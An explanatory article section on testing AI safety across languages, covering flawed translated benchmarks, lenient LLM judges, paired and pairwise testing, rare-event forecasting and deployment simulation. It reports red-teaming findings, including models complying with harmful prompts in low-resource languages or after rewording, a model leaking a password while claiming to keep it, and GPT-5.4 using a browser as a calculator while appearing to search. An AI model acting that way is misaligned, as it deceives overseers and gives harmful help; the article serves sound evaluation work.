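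The loss is smaller when items from the same source differ more. In the programming test SWE-bench, the correlation between tasks from the same software project is only about 0.04. By Qiu's estimate, 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random.

Translations of one question overlap too. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, has 250 questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error of a model's score was 1.88 times what it would be if the items were independent, so the 2,500 items are worth about 700 independent questions. Shared questions do help when comparing two models, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. The same should hold when comparing two languages.

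### One reply per prompt

Many safety tests collect only one reply to each prompt, although the same prompt can get a refusal one time and harmful help the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, sending each prompt to each model 20 times across four temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks tokens. A judge sorted the replies into refusal, partial help and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got replies in more than one category.

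For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the overall verdict 98.7% of the time at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest. Some of the variation came from the judge, which sometimes gave similar replies different verdicts. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and the 15 prompts about self-harm were the most stable.

Sampling one reply per prompt can give a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it doesn't show how the failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose model A always complies with the same 10 of 100 harmful requests, and model B complies with each of the 100 requests 10% of the time. Both would refuse about 90% in a single run. But if a user sent every request 20 times, A would still comply with only 10 of them, while B would comply at least once with about 88 (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88).

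Repeating prompts doesn't replace adding new ones. In one of Miller's examples, questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Sampling a second reply to each question reduces the variance of the score by a third, but no number of replies can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

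### Broken questions

More test items don't help if the items are faulty. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) checked samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, rated each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

In a sample of 250 items from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, none were judged valid. In a much smaller sample from MMLU, also machine-translated, fewer than 10% were valid. For ARC, the science test, 20% of items were valid in one machine translation and 55% in another. The sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted, contained no severely flawed items.

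Some of the mistakes are obvious to any Icelandic speaker. One item offers the bird "turkey" as an answer where it should offer the country Turkey. Another consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. In a question about making milk safer, software that localised names turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson.

Such errors can make a model look worse than it is, but they can also make its Icelandic look better than it is. One half-translated science question leaves "bi-flagellate autotroph" in English, so a model might answer it using biology it learned from English text. Broken questions also shrink the differences between models. Suppose a fifth of the questions on a four-option test make no sense, so every model guesses on them. A model that gets 90% of the sound questions right will score 77%, and one that gets 80% right will score 69%, which reduces a gap of 10 points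 to 8.

Ingimundarson and colleagues didn't measure how much the flaws changed scores or rankings. They knew which benchmarks were machine-translated when they rated them, and they often disagreed about how serious a flaw was. But they agreed that the HellaSwag sample had no valid items, which is reason enough to stop using that translation.

### Judges that miss harmful replies

An LLM judge can also raise a model's score by overlooking harm. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI safety institute, with government bodies from Japan, Kenya, France and elsewhere. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around safeguards. A third model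 judged the replies, and people then checked its verdicts in each language.

The judge and the reviewers disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including English and Swahili, they disagreed in no more than 5% of cases. Japanese has far more training text than Swahili, so the amount of training text alone doesn't explain how reliable the judge was in each language.

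A disagreement rate doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. For one set of 400 prompts, the detailed Japanese results show that it was too lenient. Reviewers found 81 of one model's replies unacceptable, but the judge missed 40 of them, so it reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, it missed 19 of 30. It never rejected a reply that the reviewers accepted.

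The judge's most common error was accepting a harmful reply that began with a warning. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named person's hair would work for a DNA test, and the model gave practical advice along with a suggestion to consult a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply, but the human reviewer didn't. In a French test, a model that was supposed to keep a password secret said that it couldn't reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", which was the password. The judge ruled that the model had kept the secret.

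The judge's mistakes differed between languages. In Swahili, it counted many more replies as refusals than the reviewers did, and marked some safe replies as unsafe. In Japanese, it missed many refusals. A correction that works in one language could therefore make the results worse in another.

Uneven judging can distort a comparison between languages, or even reverse it. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 20% of harmful prompts in both English and Japanese, and the judge misses a tenth of the unsafe replies in English and half in Japanese. The reported rates will be 18% and 10%, so the model will look much safer in Japanese.

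Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested Mistral Small on 30 asylum questions in English and Farsi. A human reviewer gave its replies an average of 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. The automated judge FlowJudge, using the same policy in English, gave them 4.20 in English and 4.65 in Farsi. This was a single run with one reviewer, so it shows that an automated judge can reverse a human's ranking of the two languages, but not how often that happens.

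The joint test also has weaknesses. Its main results come from a single run per language, and most languages had few reviewers. The Japanese team notes that reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them agree with it more often. A follow-up exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judges to better assess their reliability.

Other studies found that judges do worse in some languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared verdicts from the guard classifier Qwen Guard with human labels on 50 prompts per language. The two matched in 100% of cases in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. The human reviewers read Korean translations by GPT-5, so translation errors may explain some of the difference. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm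 Categories* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a Hindi reply unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it also lacked warnings.

Researchers often don't check LLM judges in the languages where the judges are weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work. In 23, the researchers had compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Three papers used judges in low-resource languages without any such check. A check can be reassuring, as in *IndicSafe*, where GPT-4o's agreement with bilingual reviewers across 12 languages was about 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

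### When nonsense counts as safe

Even an accurate judge will produce misleading scores if its only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", because it has to label gibberish "safe". Empty replies and error messages get the same label unless the test software handles them separately.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Twi. It refuses 40, gives harmful help with 10, answers 45 with gibberish and crashes on 5. If gibberish and crashes count as safe, the model scores 90% for safety, although a fifth of its intelligible replies were harmful. If the next version answers all 100 requests in perfect Twi and the same share of its intelligible replies is harmful, it will give 20 harmful replies. Its unsafe-response rate doubles even though it is no worse at refusing.

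*AfriGuard* calls this kind of accidental safety "incidental non-assistance" and found it often in ten African languages. It can also mislead human reviewers, who labeled many Telugu replies in the joint test "harmless" because the replies had nothing to do with the question. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* left its copyright prompts out of the results because the Yoruba score measured language ability instead of safety. The model reproduced song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba.

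Separate labels for unusable replies help only if researchers report them. The judge in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) could label a reply "invalid", but the study reports only the unsafe rate. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate at the highest temperature and suggested that incoherent replies, not better refusals, may explain the low rate.

A limit on reply length can also hide failures, because it may cut off a reply before the harmful part. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10% of one model's replies, and the share differed by up to 6.8 percentage points depending on the language of each part of the prompt. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the share to 0.8%. Zhou and colleagues also treated empty replies as missing data instead of counting them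 as refusals.

### Do rare inputs matter?

A developer with a limited budget could reasonably object that rare inputs deserve little attention. Suppose 0.1% of messages are in low-resource languages, and the model fails on 20% of those and 1% of all others. Halving the failure rate on the other messages would prevent about 25 times as many failures as eliminating every failure on the low-resource ones.

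One reason is that a low failure rate can still mean many failures. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day, a million of them are in low-resource languages, and 200,000 of those fail. That is only 0.02% of all messages. The number alone doesn't make these failures the priority, because far more occur on ordinary messages. But if even a small fraction of the 200,000 involve a wrong dose of medicine or help with a crime, they are too many to ignore.

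Failures also affect some users much more than others. Someone who speaks only Yoruba meets the problem in every conversation, as does a clerk whose database garbles every form. Such groups can be large; Telugu is the 18th most spoken language in the world, according to Vij and colleagues. Poor quality can itself cause low use, since people stop asking questions in a language if the answers are bad.

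The consequences for these users can be serious. Mozilla.ai gives the example of a chatbot that advises a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy, which could expose them to arrest or deportation. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* compares the problem to one with pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

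The objection fails almost completely for deliberate misuse, because attackers choose their inputs. If a model refuses a request in 99 languages and complies in one, an attacker needs only that one, however few people normally use it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers can't test every language in equal depth. It suggests full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones, but recommends broader coverage when testing for deliberate attacks.

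The objection is sound if the failures are mild and easy to notice, such as when the model asks a user to rephrase a garbled message. It also holds for a closed system with known users, where an attacker would gain little. A company that uses a model to sort its own English invoices has little reason to test it in Twi, as long as it checks its logs to confirm what the model receives and its software sends anything unexpected to a person.

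## How can evaluators find these failures first?

Evaluators can find failures before they affect users by altering ordinary requests, searching for inputs that make the model fail, or running real conversations through a new model before its release.

### Changing one property at a time

In paired testing, an evaluator changes one property of a request, keeps its meaning, and checks whether the model's decision stays the same. If a model refuses a request in English but complies with it in Hausa, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, and the evaluator can tell this without an answer key. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing. It dates from 1998, as Terragni recounts in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026).

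*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool that uses three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer, such as whether a model recognises "I didn't love the food" as negative. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a typo. A directional test makes a change that should affect it in a known way. For example, adding an insult to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make the model rate the tweet more positively.

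Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the output of sentiment-analysis programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in 5.6%, 10.2% and 10.4% of cases, respectively. In a user study, people using the CheckList testing method wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

Safety testing needs directional tests as well as invariance tests, because a model that refuses everything would pass every invariance test. In a directional test, the evaluator can add a harmful purpose to a harmless request and check that the model switches from answering to refusing.

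*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool for paired testing that applies 36 rules about how answers should change or stay the same. In one example, a passage says that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and the question asks which features glaciers form. Using only the passage, GPT-4o answered "unknown", but after the tool added some spaces, it answered "cirque". Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct, but glaciers do carve cirques, so a geologist might prefer "cirque". The test shows that the model was inconsistent, but it doesn't show which answer was wrong.

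In 561,267 runs on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, an average of 18% of the tests failed. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real. The others were false alarms, for example because the change had altered the meaning or because both answers were acceptable. If that sample is typical, the real failure rate is nearer 11%. The tests take only two or three model calls per input, but someone has to sort out the false alarms.

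The same approach works on refusals in recent commercial models. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of 97 harmful prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a reworded prompt seemed to turn a refusal into compliance, 126 for Claude and 186 for GPT-5.5. In a manual check, 134 of 150 rewordings had kept the harmful intent, so some flagged replies may have been reasonable answers to requests that were no longer harmful.

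A pair of prompts is hard to interpret if it changes two things at once. *LSR*, the small test in West African languages, compares blunt English requests with requests in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo or Igala that use a fictional king or a folklore project to seem legitimate. Either the language or the framing could explain the lower refusal rates. Testing both blunt and framed requests in each language, including English, would separate the two effects. *LSR* also detects refusals mainly by looking for English phrases, so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The padding tests for long contexts are easier to interpret because they repeat the same request with and without filler.

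Paired testing can't detect an error that both versions share, so a model that gives the same dangerous advice in English and in Hausa passes the test.

### Combining several changes

Some failures appear only when an input has several properties at once. Testing every combination of five lengths, six kinds of damage, 20 languages and ten topics would take 6,000 inputs, and 30,000 replies if the model answers each one five times.

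Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it only requires every pair of values, such as Yoruba with typos or typos with medical questions, to appear together in at least one test. With 20 languages and 10 topics, there are 200 language-topic pairs. Each test covers only one of them, so the evaluator needs at least 200 tests.

In this example, 200 are also enough. Number the languages L from 0 to 19, the topics T from 0 to 9, the kinds of damage from 0 to 5 and the lengths from 0 to 4. Then test every language once with every topic, choosing the other two values by

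damage = remainder of (L + T) ÷ 6

length = remainder of (L + 2T) ÷ 5

For language 7 and topic 4, the remainders are 5 and 0, so that test uses the last kind of damage and the first length.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives a reason to expect pairwise tests to find many failures. In NIST's studies of ordinary software, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. But NIST warns that testing pairs isn't enough, and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. With only four factors, that means running all 6,000 tests.

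Suppose a model fails only when a Yoruba message has no tone marks and is very long. With 20 languages, 6 kinds of damage and 5 lengths, there are 600 combinations, and the 200 tests include a third of them, so the evaluator will probably miss this one. Each language appears in only ten tests, so even if a model passes all ten, its true failure rate in that language could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

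*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured what such shortcuts miss in four open models that answer questions about photographs. The study damaged the photograph, the typed question or both, using five kinds of damage for each at four strengths. This gave 40 tests per question with one kind of damage and 400 with two. Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one combined test on 28.7% of the questions it had answered correctly in all 40 single tests, and Qwen3-VL did so on 25.8%. Yet counted individually, fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an average would have hidden the problem.

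Pairwise designs found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models with 25 combined tests per question, compared with about 43% for random choice. Starting with the strongest damage found 65% to 68%. Starting with the combinations that had most often caused failures in other models found about 80%, almost as many as choosing combinations based on the same model's results on other photographs. About 90% of the failures occurred again on a rerun, so random variation explains few of them.

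The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the tests involved images, so the percentages may not carry over to text. But a developer that keeps detailed results from its old models can probably still use them to decide what to test first on a new one.

### Searching for rare failures

When test features have too many combinations to cover, software can search for the ones that cause failures, as *STELLAR* (2026) does. Such a search typically keeps the inputs that came closest to causing a failure, varies them, and tests the new versions.

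This kind of search can show that a failure exists, but usually not how often users will encounter it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates exploring rare events from estimating their probability. A search may also find a failure so unlikely that no user would ever trigger it. To avoid this, *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods that look for probable conversations in which a model shows the unwanted behaviour.

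Plain sampling is a poor way to estimate very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Eshra and colleagues studied runaway replies with a staged method that estimates small probabilities from a model's replies alone, but its estimates apply only to the artificial prompts that the method generates.

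### Forecasting from a small test

Developers want to predict from a test of 1,000 requests what will happen over 100,000 or more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for this. It starts from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a p of 0.001 draws a harmful reply about once in 1,000 attempts, so a test that samples one reply would almost certainly record it as safe.

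The method converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the relationship is roughly a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p for the riskiest query by the same proportion, where p is the probability that a reply to that query fails. Suppose p is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the riskiest of 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. At the same rate, it shrinks to about 2.67 for 10,000 queries, or one in 460, and to about 1.78 for 100,000 queries, or one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would probably have found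 no failures.

The main experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models and queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used a test of 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

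Most of these forecasts were of the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but it doesn't include any other wording of the same help. A smaller experiment sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its forecasts of whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

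The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. A forecast based on short English requests therefore doesn't apply to long requests in Yoruba, so evaluators need to test each type of input separately. The method doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the model, either.

Measuring p by plain sampling takes many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal vectors to create an unsafe version, sampled replies from that version, and weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write each of those replies. The estimate for the original is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000.

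They also showed that testing one reply per question can miss most of the questions a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once with its most likely wording. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

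Judging errors could account for some of this increase. If a judge flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the questions even if every reply were safe. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but anyone counting such rare events needs to check the flagged replies.

Rewording a question, even without trying to trick the model, could greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in 8 million, but with the riskiest of 25 rewordings it was 28%. A test with only one wording per question can therefore badly misjudge the risk. The method for estimating these chances requires access to the model's weights, so only the developers of commercial models can use it on them.

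### Sampling from real use

Real conversations contain mistakes and mixtures of languages that evaluators might never think to test. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes a sample of these conversations and has a new model rewrite the last reply in each, to predict how the model will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the simulation's predictions with what happened after four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations.

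When the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts, much like the Production Benchmarks, that earlier models had mishandled. Real conversations also look less like tests. Asked to tell the two apart, GPT-5.2 identified nearly 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

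The predicted rates for GPT-5.4, however, were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would not change from the previous model. The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

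The sample leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, requests from other companies' software, conversations with attached files, and conversations of users who don't share their data. It probably misses many of the longest documents and much of the badly formatted data that software sends.

Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The predicted failure rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones, but the prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the problems most connected with agents. About 67% of the conversations had at most two user messages. WildChat is therefore useful for testing ordinary chat but a poor source of very long inputs.

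Logs also under-represent people who have stopped using the product. Suppose 100 Hausa speakers try a chatbot. It works for 50 of them, who send 20 messages each, and fails for the other 50, who send one message and leave. The log contains 1,000 good replies and 50 bad ones, a failure rate of 4.8%, although the product failed half its users. Developers can partly correct for this by counting users as well as messages and examining the last conversations of people who left. They still won't see anyone who never tried the product or who switched to English, so they also need to recruit speakers of the language.

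### Native speakers and the Frontier Model Forum's advice

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief covers tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It proposes sorting languages into three tiers. Developers would fully test a first tier of priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, likely attackers, available resources, and variety of scripts and language families. The second tier would get basic testing. The third, for low-resource languages, would get a minimum level of safety and targeted research.

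The Forum prefers tests that native speakers write from scratch, because translation can shift the meaning and miss harms that have no English equivalent. It also recommends that native speakers carry out the simulated attacks and that developers validate LLM judges separately in each language and cultural context. Developers should report results by language, dialect or script, type of harm, and method of attack, along with how often human raters disagreed. The brief also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, to find out whether the model or a guard classifier failed.

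This advice addresses many weaknesses in existing tests but leaves the hardest choices to developers. The brief doesn't say how many languages belong in each tier or what the minimum level of safety is. It also doesn't ask developers to measure needless refusals.

Checking a judge on everyday harms is fairly affordable. If two native speakers of each of 20 languages each review 200 replies, at two minutes per reply, the work takes about 270 hours and costs roughly $5,000 to $14,000 at the hourly rates RTP-LX paid its translators. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, 200 replies are enough to estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points.

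In tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, the shortage of qualified evaluators is a bigger obstacle than their hourly pay. Evaluators need both native fluency and expertise in a subject such as biology, and in many languages few people have both. Export controls may limit who can see the material, and each extra translator or translation service adds a risk that dangerous details will leak. The Forum suggests combining language experts with subject experts, which is more realistic than finding people who are both. A developer could also use automated paired tests to select the most suspicious replies for these experts to review, plus a random sample of the rest to catch what the automated tests missed.

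### Which method should an evaluator use?

The methods fail in different ways, so using several is better than perfecting one.

| Method | What it finds best | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | Decisions that change when the meaning doesn't | Checking false alarms | Errors that both versions share |
| Pairwise combinations | Failures that need two factors | At least 200 tests in the example above | Many failures that need three or more factors |
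| Targeted search | Examples of rare failures | Many model calls, and sometimes access to the weights | Usually, how often users will meet them |
| Forecasting | Risks that grow with the number of requests | Measuring small probabilities for hundreds of queries | Inputs unlike the test queries |
| Samples of real use | Common failures and their rates | Access to private conversations | Very rare failures, excluded data and people who left |
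| Tests by native speakers | Failures that translation hides | Scarce experts | Languages and topics that nobody selected |

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can start with paired tests on its own messages. Terragni recommends choosing five to ten rules that suit the system, running the tests whenever the model or prompt changes, and tracking the failure rate over time. A frontier developer has reason to use all six methods, because its models serve people in many languages and attract determined attackers.

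### What should the results look like?

A good report makes the worst slice easy to find. The table below shows invented results for 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests per slice. The model answered each request five times, and every column except the fourth uses only the first reply. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Slice | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (%) | Unusable replies to harmful requests (%) | Harmful requests with an unsafe answer in five tries (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
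|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1.0 (0.3–3.6) | 0 | 2 | 2.0 (0.8–5.0) |
| English, many typos | 2.0 (0.8–5.0) | 1 | 4 | 4.0 (2.0–7.7) |
| English, 500,000 tokens | 3.0 (1.4–6.4) | 2 | 6 | 5.0 (2.7–9.0) |
| Yoruba, short | 4.0 (2.0–7.7) | 3 | 9 | 5.0 (2.7–9.0) |
| Yoruba, 500,000 tokens, no tone marks | 12.0 (8.2–17.2) | 22 | 25 | 15.0 (10.7–20.6) |

The average unsafe-response rate across the slices is 4.4%, which hides the 12% in the last row. That row also has the most needless refusals, so the model isn't simply too permissive there. Among the first four rows, chance could explain the differences in unsafe first replies and in needless refusals, but probably not the rise from 2% to 9% over five tries.

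The report should also give the model version and test date, who wrote the prompts, how often the judge agreed with native speakers in each language, and which slices nobody tested. At Anthropic's list price, each of the two long slices would cost about $8,000 for input tokens alone.

With many slices, the worst one will look bad partly by chance. If 100 slices all had a true unsafe-response rate of 4%, the highest measured rate would probably be nearly 8%. The evaluator should test the worst slice again with new requests before concluding it is really worse than the others.
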